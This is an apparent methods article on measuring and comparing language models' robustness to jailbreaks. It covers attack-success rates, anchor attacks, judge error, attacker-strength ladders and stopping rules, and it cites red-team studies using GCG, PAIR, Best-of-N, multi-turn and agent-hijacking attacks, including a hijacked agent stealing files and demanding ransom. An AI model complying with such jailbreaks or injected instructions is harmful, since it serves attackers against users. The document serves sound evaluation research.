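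Using several anchors can expose the problem. If two sound anchors put H 2 units ahead of G and the flawed one puts them level, the tester can see that something is wrong, but the data don't show which anchor to distrust. A tester who trusted the flawed anchor would conclude that the other two were unusually effective against G. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of such problems in human testing, warns that a badly chosen anchor can hide bias in some questions and create apparent bias in others. Adding sound anchors makes the link more precise, but any added anchor may be flawed.

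*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) ran into the same problem with a 13-question exam that two groups of students took one after the other. The choice of anchor question strongly affected which other questions looked unfair, and there was no obvious way to choose. In AI safety, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used one statistical test to find prompts suitable as anchors, then checked the choice with two other tests. Their rankings of nearly 160 prompts correlated with the first test's at only 0.36 and 0.24, which is better than chance but too weak for a tester to rely on any one of these methods.

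Going with the majority of anchors works only if most of them are sound. A developer could train a new model on well-known attacks, and most of the anchors would then make that model look more robust than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks that end up in a model's training data. The comparison is then invalid even though the procedure is the same for every model.

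Small changes in software can also change the results an anchor gives. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, a difference of 0.84 in log-odds. Without a system message (the developer's standing instructions to the model), it was 47%. If a tester changed such details between models, the error could easily be larger than the difference they wanted to measure.

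### Prompts selected because they beat one model

Matching can also bias a comparison if testers select attacks that worked on one of the models. Suppose models J and K each comply with 100 of 1,000 prompts, and 40 of those prompts work on both, so each model has an ASR of 10%. If the tester keeps only the 100 prompts that worked on J, the ASR becomes 100% for J and 40% for K. Keeping only the prompts that worked on K would reverse the result. Running the selected prompts again wouldn't remove the bias, because J is vulnerable to all 100.

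In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this bias in tests of language understanding and common sense. They used a filtering program to remove the questions that were easy for a chosen model, and did this with each of 18 models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, and guessing would score about 33%.

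When the researchers filtered the questions with one of the models they were ranking, that model usually fell several places and never rose. The order of the other models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of that change was probably noise, because filtering had left the scores in a narrow range close to chance.

Questions written by people had a similar bias. In two rounds of one dataset, the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa-Large. It scored well below chance on their questions, while most other models scored close to chance. Phang and colleagues treat this as weaker evidence than the filtering results because there are so few datasets of this kind. They recommend testing many models and measuring the questions' difficulty without the model that helped choose them.

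A red-teamer would create the same bias by collecting successful attacks on one model and reusing them to compare it with others. An attacker trained against one of the models could also make the others look safer by comparison. A live attacker that starts over with each model largely avoids this bias, because it searches for each model's own weaknesses.

The search program that Wang and colleagues use could be vulnerable too. When it looks for prompts that a new model passes half the time, it may find some that exploit that model's particular flaws. The reference models don't share those flaws, so they pass these prompts more easily, and the prompts are rated easy. The new model then looks less capable than it is, because it passes prompts rated easy only half the time.

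Phang and colleagues also found that on two of the datasets, filtering with stronger models kept more questions on which people disagreed about the answer. If the same happens in red-teaming, the selected attacks will produce many borderline responses, so the comparison will depend more on the judge.

### How judge errors shrink and distort differences

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let α be the true ASR. Real successes make up α of the trials, and the judge counts a share TPR of them. Failures make up the other 1 − α, and the judge counts a share FPR of those. This gives

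expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.

The expected measured ASR ranges from the judge's FPR, when no attack works, to its TPR, when every attack works. The expected measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. The next table shows the three attackers from the opening example, scored by a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. The last two columns give the number of goals needed per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

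| Attacker | True ASR, A and B | Expected ASR, A and B | Goals needed, perfect judge | Goals needed, this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1% and 2% | 10.8% and 11.6% | about 2,300 | about 24,000 |
| Middling | 35% and 55% | 38% and 54% | about 95 | about 150 |
| Strong | 99% and 99.5% | 89.2% and 89.6% | about 4,700 | about 93,000 |

The judge's mistakes multiply the number of goals by about 1.6 with the middling attacker, 10 with the weak one and 20 with the strong one. An imperfect judge is therefore another reason to keep the ASR away from 0% and 100%.

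Allowing more tries can make the comparison less accurate, because false successes accumulate too. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, an attack that fails on all 200 tries still has an 87% chance of being counted as a success. Even if the judge never missed a real success, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two models would shrink to less than 3.

The formula also shows how a judge's errors can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. But the expected ASR based on those labels is 46% for one model and 60% for the other. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second. With about 200 goals per model, a test would usually find this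 false difference statistically significant. Changing the attacker's strength wouldn't help if the error rates stayed the same, because the gap would be 14 points at any true ASR the two models shared.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than 5 million responses and found biases of up to 24% for particular models and 25% for particular attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that judges define success differently, so some of this disagreement may not be error.

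Statistical linking can't remove these errors by itself. If a judge often misreads H's responses to one attacker, the data look the same as if that attacker exploited a flaw in H.

### Judges under attack

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compared automatic judges with human labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models, using 100 goals from HarmBench. One judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper gives this as 78%, but the counts show that it swapped the two percentages.)

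Four other judges then rated a balanced sample of harmful and harmless responses, and did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests, compared with 58% for those of a larger model, Gemma 27B. A judge's errors multiply the true gap between two models by TPR − FPR, which in a balanced sample equals 2 × accuracy − 1. At an accuracy of 58%, a true gap of 20 points would shrink to about 3. At 45%, the multiplier is negative, so the less safe model would tend to look safer.

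These judges are probably much more accurate on ordinary test results. The sample contained only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as successful attacks, rightly or wrongly, so it left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But the outcome of a long attack still depends on the flagged responses.

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of each request. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards. They multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people considered harmful. This probably lowers the ASR too much when an attack gets several flagged responses for one goal, since only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed.

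Human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly level as the attacks went on, and the responses didn't become easier to judge. An attacker that seems to grow stronger may therefore only be getting better at triggering judge errors. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some goals nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

The instructions given to a judge can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to judge six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. Across the 12 versions, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points.

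The rankings were steadier than the rates, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.89 between versions. DeepSeek V3 was nearly always the least safe model and MiniMax M2 the safest, but some models in between changed places. Comparing results from different versions is riskier because it can put two models in the wrong order. DeepSeek V3 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under all 12 versions, but its lowest rate (13.3%) was well below Sonnet's highest (21.9%).

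Averaged over the six models, the harmful-response rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6% across the versions. Copyright requests accounted for about 10 points of that 12-point range, because they made up a quarter of all requests and their own rate varied by 39.6 points. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Zhang had no human labels, so the study shows how much the versions' results differ but not which version is the most accurate.

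A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example with two equally robust models, this correction turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%. But the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each pairing of model and attacker, using human labels for both the responses the judge flagged and those it rejected. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. That is enough to notice a badly failing judge, but not to correct a close comparison. With 50 real successes and 50 failures labelled for each of the two models, uncertainty about the judge's error rates would by itself give the corrected gap a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

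## How to set the attacker's strength for a comparison

To rank models, a tester should try several attackers and give most of the trials to those that succeed about 20% to 80% of the time against the models closest in robustness. The tester should also include the strongest attacker they can run, mainly to show what a determined adversary could do.

### Name the adversary first

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, advises developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, for example, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) consider a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The red team gets at least the same resources, and a curve for each member shows how many harmful requests they fulfilled against the time they spent.

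The real-world adversary determines how strong the strongest test attacker has to be. Weaker attackers are also worth including in a comparison because they may distinguish between the models better, but a tester who only wants to find failures can skip them.

### Run a small pilot on every model

Next, the tester should try five or six attacker settings on all the models, with about 20 goals each. That is too few to rank the models, but enough to find the useful settings. If a setting's true ASR is 50%, its measured ASR in this pilot will fall between 20% and 80% more than 99% of the time. If its true ASR is 5%, the measured ASR will fall in that range only about 2% of the time. The tester should choose settings by their ASR, not by how much they seem to separate the models, and use new goals for the main test.

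One of the settings should be the plain request with no attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, both plain and rewritten using 11 known attacks. (MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks.) The attacks raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%, but three of the models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Those models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misjudged some answers. A setting that is expected to be stronger can therefore be weaker against some models, and a pilot on one model might not reveal this.

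*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a much larger pilot from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ran 1,500 fixed attacks against each developer's leading model, starting with eight goals in each of five areas of harm. An attack went on to the next stage in an area only if it succeeded on at least four of the eight goals. If goals are independent, an attack with a 75% success rate would pass about 97% of the time, and one with a 20% success rate would pass about 6% of the time. This filter finds strong attacks efficiently, but a tester comparing models should also keep some of the middling attacks it removes.

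### Keep three to five settings

The chosen settings range from weak to strong, and every model should be tested at every setting. The table, which assumes that discrimination stays the same, shows why most trials should go to settings with an ASR between 20% and 80%.

| ASR | Information per trial, relative to 50% | Trials that match 100 trials at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100 |
| 20% or 80% | 64% | 156 |
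| 10% or 90% | 36% | 278 |
| 5% or 95% | 19% | 526 |
| 1% or 99% | 4% | 2,525 |

The 20% and 80% limits are arbitrary, but the amount of testing needed rises quickly outside them. If the rungs differ only in the number of attempts, the tester can aim for a higher ASR, because the most informative ASR in that case is about 80%.

The same range limits how far apart the rungs can be. With a discrimination of 1, ASR rises from 20% to 80% as the attacker gets 2.8 units stronger. If the rungs are no more than 2.8 units apart, every model between the lowest and highest rungs has at least one rung in the useful range. Three rungs can then cover about 8 units of robustness and five about 14, which should be enough for most comparisons. Rungs about 2 units apart leave some room for error.

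### Ways to change the attacker's strength

| Setting | How finely it adjusts | Cost of more strength | Changes the kind of attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Very finely | Rises at most in proportion | Rarely |
| Attacker model | In uneven steps | Higher price per attempt | Sometimes |
| Feedback | A few levels, from none to full replies | Attempts must run one after another | Partly |
| Turns | One turn at a time | Can rise faster than the number of turns | Often |
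| Attack family | Not gradually | Varies widely | Yes |

The number of attempts is usually the best setting for fine adjustments. If attempts are independent and goals are equally difficult, raising the ASR from 20% to 80% takes about seven times as many attempts. Real attacks often need a larger increase because some goals are much harder than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by CAISI, an AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, reports a prompt injection test on five tasks. The average ASR rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

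Changing the attacker model is less predictable. Google DeepMind's four Gemini attackers, for example, provided only about two distinct strengths.

Adding turns can change what the test measures. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 models. With multi-turn attacks, the ASR rose from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro but fell by 34.74 percentage points for Amazon's Nova Lite. If the multi-turn attacks had simply been stronger, no model's ASR should have fallen by that much. Long conversations also take a lot of computation, because the target usually has to process the whole conversation so far at each turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the target processes eight times as much text in a 15-turn conversation as in 15 separate requests, although reusing saved computations can reduce the work.

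Changing the attack family is the riskiest way to adjust strength. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, a one-shot persuasion attack succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5 (7.63% and 0.42% of attempts). Including a second family, which searches through many versions of a prompt, reduced the ratio to three (8.19% and 2.72%). A tester should therefore build each ladder of attack strengths from one family and, if the budget allows, build a second ladder from another.

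### Limit a capable attacker instead of using a poor one

A tester can get a middling ASR from a capable attacker with few attempts or from a less capable attacker with many. The capable attacker is usually better for ranking models, because fewer of its failures come from muddled prompts, unless the less capable one resembles the adversary the tester is worried about.

FAR.AI's results show how well this can work. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the goals in any one area of harm.

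| Attacks | Universal against Grok 4.5 | Universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random combinations | 63 (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 1.3 |
| 500 expert combinations | 385 (77.0%) | 231 (46.2%) | 1.4 |

The expert's attacks were far stronger, but the gap in log-odds hardly changed. The expert's success rates were closer to 50%, so the gap was about 10 standard errors with the expert's 500 attacks and about 5 with the 1,000 random ones. The true uncertainty is larger because many attacks share techniques. Both sets also exposed much the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the ten combinations of model and area of harm.

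The tester should set the limits before the attack begins, so that the attacker can plan around them. Research on image classifiers suggests how much this matters. When Shirian and colleagues limited how much an attack could change any one colour value, attacks that worked within the limit from the start kept up to 88 percentage points more of their success than attacks trimmed to fit it afterwards.

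### An example with three models

Suppose three models have robustness 0, 1 and 4, every attacker has a discrimination of 1, and the tester can afford 900 trials. The pilot has produced a ladder with difficulties of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, and the top rung is the strongest attacker the tester can afford. The expected ASRs are:

| Attack difficulty | Model at 0 | Model at 1 | Model at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
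| 0.5 | 62% | 38% | 3% |
| 2.5 | 92% | 82% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 97% | 62% |

The next table compares four ways to allocate the 900 trials. It gives the standard error of the estimated gap between each pair of models, assuming the tester must estimate the attackers' difficulties from the same trials.

| How the tester spends 900 trials | Models at 0 and 1 | Models at 1 and 4 | Models at 0 and 4 |
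|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest attacker only, 300 per model | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Weakest attacker only, 300 per model | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Even ladder, 100 per model on each rung | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Focused ladder, 40 per model on each rung, then 540 on the close pair | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The strongest attacker alone can't reliably separate the two closest models, because the gap of 1 between them is only about 1.5 standard errors. The even ladder can, but two-thirds of its trials use attackers that beat both models more than 80% of the time.

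In the focused ladder, the tester first uses 360 trials to estimate roughly where the models are. Only the models at 0 and 1 turn out to be close, so the tester runs another 270 trials on each of them with the attacker at 0.5. This produces the smallest standard error for the close pair. The standard errors for the other pairs are larger, but those gaps are still at least seven standard errors wide.

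A single well-placed attacker can be more precise than a ladder. One with a difficulty of 2 would give standard errors of 0.22, 0.22 and 0.25, smaller than the even ladder's for every pair. But the tester would have to know where to place it, and testing with a single attacker can't show whether the models' order changes with attacker strength.

### When a more robust model arrives

Suppose a developer releases a model with robustness 7. The top-rung attacker succeeds about 8% of the time against it, compared with 62% against the model with robustness 4. With 100 trials on each model, the robustness gap of 3 is about seven standard errors, so the tester can rank the new model without a stronger attacker.

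The ladder needs another rung when a second new model arrives at, say, 7.6. With the attacker at 4.5, the tester would need about 800 trials per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two new models. With a new attacker at 6.5, about 200 would be enough. A reasonable rule is to extend the ladder when the tester needs to separate two models and the strongest attacker has an ASR below 20% against both.

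The attacker at 4.5 is the best anchor between the old and new models, because it sometimes succeeds against both. The tester should also run the new attacker against the model at 4, where it should succeed about 92% of the time, to check the attacker's position on the scale. The attacker at 2.5 can serve as a second anchor, but it succeeds only about 1% of the time against the model at 7, so it would reveal only large errors. The tester can reduce the attacker at 0.5 to a few dozen trials per new model. If that attacker starts succeeding often, the model probably has a specific weakness.

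To detect drift, the tester should keep at least one old model unchanged and run the anchors on it again before each new round. With 200 independent trials in each round and an ASR near 50%, this check has about an 80% chance of detecting a change of 14 percentage points. If only one anchor's ASR changes, that attacker has probably changed. If every anchor's ASR changes, the judge or the testing software is a more likely cause. Attackers with saved weights make the safest anchors, because a company can update a hosted model without the tester knowing.

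### When to stop

Before the main test, the tester should decide on the smallest gap that matters and the maximum number of trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.6 in log-odds, the tester can stop when the standard error of the gap falls to about 0.21. The tester should not stop as soon as a difference becomes statistically significant, because checking ten times at the 5% level raises the chance of finding a false difference between two equally robust models to about 19%.

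Software can apply stopping rules automatically, but these rules usually set the required precision in percentage points. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) that stops when the interval around a score is narrow enough. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool saved 57% to 97% of planned trials in nine capability tests. By default, the tool stops when the 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. With simple independent trials, that takes about 1,900 trials at a success rate of 50% but about 75 at 1%.

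Seventy-five trials at a 1% success rate would give a standard error of about 1.2 in log-odds, which is too large to rank similar models. When the estimated rate is below 1%, Pilditch's tool multiplies the interval's width by five, so reaching the target width takes about 25 times as many trials. It makes no adjustment near 100%, where a red-team comparison is just as imprecise. Testers should therefore set the stopping rule in log-odds. They should also randomize the order of the goals, as Pilditch recommends, so that a run of easy ones doesn't end the test early.

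### Check whether the order changes

The focused ladder in the example separates the models at 0 and 1 only against a fairly weak attacker. The tester would need about 150 trials per model to check that their order holds on the middle rung, and about 890 per model on the top rung. If the tester can't run that many trials, they can conclude only that the model at 1 is safer against weaker attackers and that the strongest attacker beats both models almost every time.

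When both models' attack success rates are near 100%, recording which attempt first succeeds can help distinguish them. If the models' order reverses between attacker strengths, the tester should report which model is safer at each strength instead of averaging the results.

### When no attacker succeeds

If every attacker's success rate stays near 0%, the tester can allow more attempts, give the attacker more feedback or hire human experts. CAISI helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model at least once.

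Evaluators can also compare models that resist ordinary attacks by how long an expert needs to jailbreak them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, puts the time at around 30 minutes for some developers' latest models and five hours for others.

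If no attack works, the tester can report only an upper limit on the share of attacks that would. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For the 1,000 random attacks, zero successes means the true share of universal attacks is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, if the attacks are independent. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of limit into a minimum cost. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal attack on either model, if one exists. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures separate the two stronger models from the two weaker ones, but they don't show which of the stronger two is safer.

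A limit can still help in judging one model's risk. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to 458 independent prompts, the odds that its harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to a tenth of what they were.

### How published protocols choose attackers

MLCommons uses the same attacks on every model. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) describe an early version of its benchmark in *AILuminate Security*. They applied every attack to every harmful request and graded 39 language models relative to a reference model. They warn that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics", because models responded very differently to individual attacks. Every attack also counted equally, so weak attacks diluted the effect of strong ones. A ladder of attack strengths avoids this by reporting the results at each strength separately.

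CAISI instead tailors attacks to the target. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, it developed new attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the benchmark's tasks, and then tested them on the rest. The attack success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. A tester who tailors the strongest attacker this way should run the final test on goals that weren't used to develop the attacks, and should spend the same effort on each model, because a model that receives more effort will tend to look less safe.

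Clymer and colleagues also let the red team adapt, but they measure the time it needs. Like MLCommons, FAR.AI runs the same fixed attacks on every model, but it reports results at two attack strengths. It left out adaptive attacks because they would cost too much to run at that scale.

These protocols differ mainly because they have different purposes. MLCommons wants comparable scores, so it chooses attacks for coverage. CAISI wanted to know how vulnerable one agent was, so it chose attacks that suited that agent. Clymer and colleagues want to bound the risk from a particular adversary, so they choose attacks for realism. The 20% to 80% range comes instead from test theory. A ladder can combine these aims by using the same attackers on the lower rungs for every model and a tailored attacker at the top.

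### What to report

The main result should be a table of ASRs for every model on every rung, with confidence intervals, the number of goals and the attempts allowed. The tester should also list the settings dropped after the pilot, so that readers can see whether dropping them favoured one model. Small changes to the attacker's settings can greatly affect the results. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* ran PAIR with three versions of the attacker's instructions. Against one small model, the best version succeeded on 69% of goals, while 88% of goals were achieved by at least one of the three.

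A measure of the attacker's resources should include more than the number of queries to the target. Nguyen and colleagues point out that helper models, judges and long responses use resources too. They warn that if an attack stops when one judge labels it a success, that judge affects which responses a second judge will see. Evaluators should therefore report what ended each attack.

CAISI recommends giving results for each task as well as the average. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, so the same average ASR could represent very different risks.

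Testers can report an attacker's strength without publishing the attack. MLCommons recommends documenting an attack's settings and the rules for choosing its variants, so later tests stay comparable. It keeps the prompts private but lets authorised auditors and trusted researchers inspect them.
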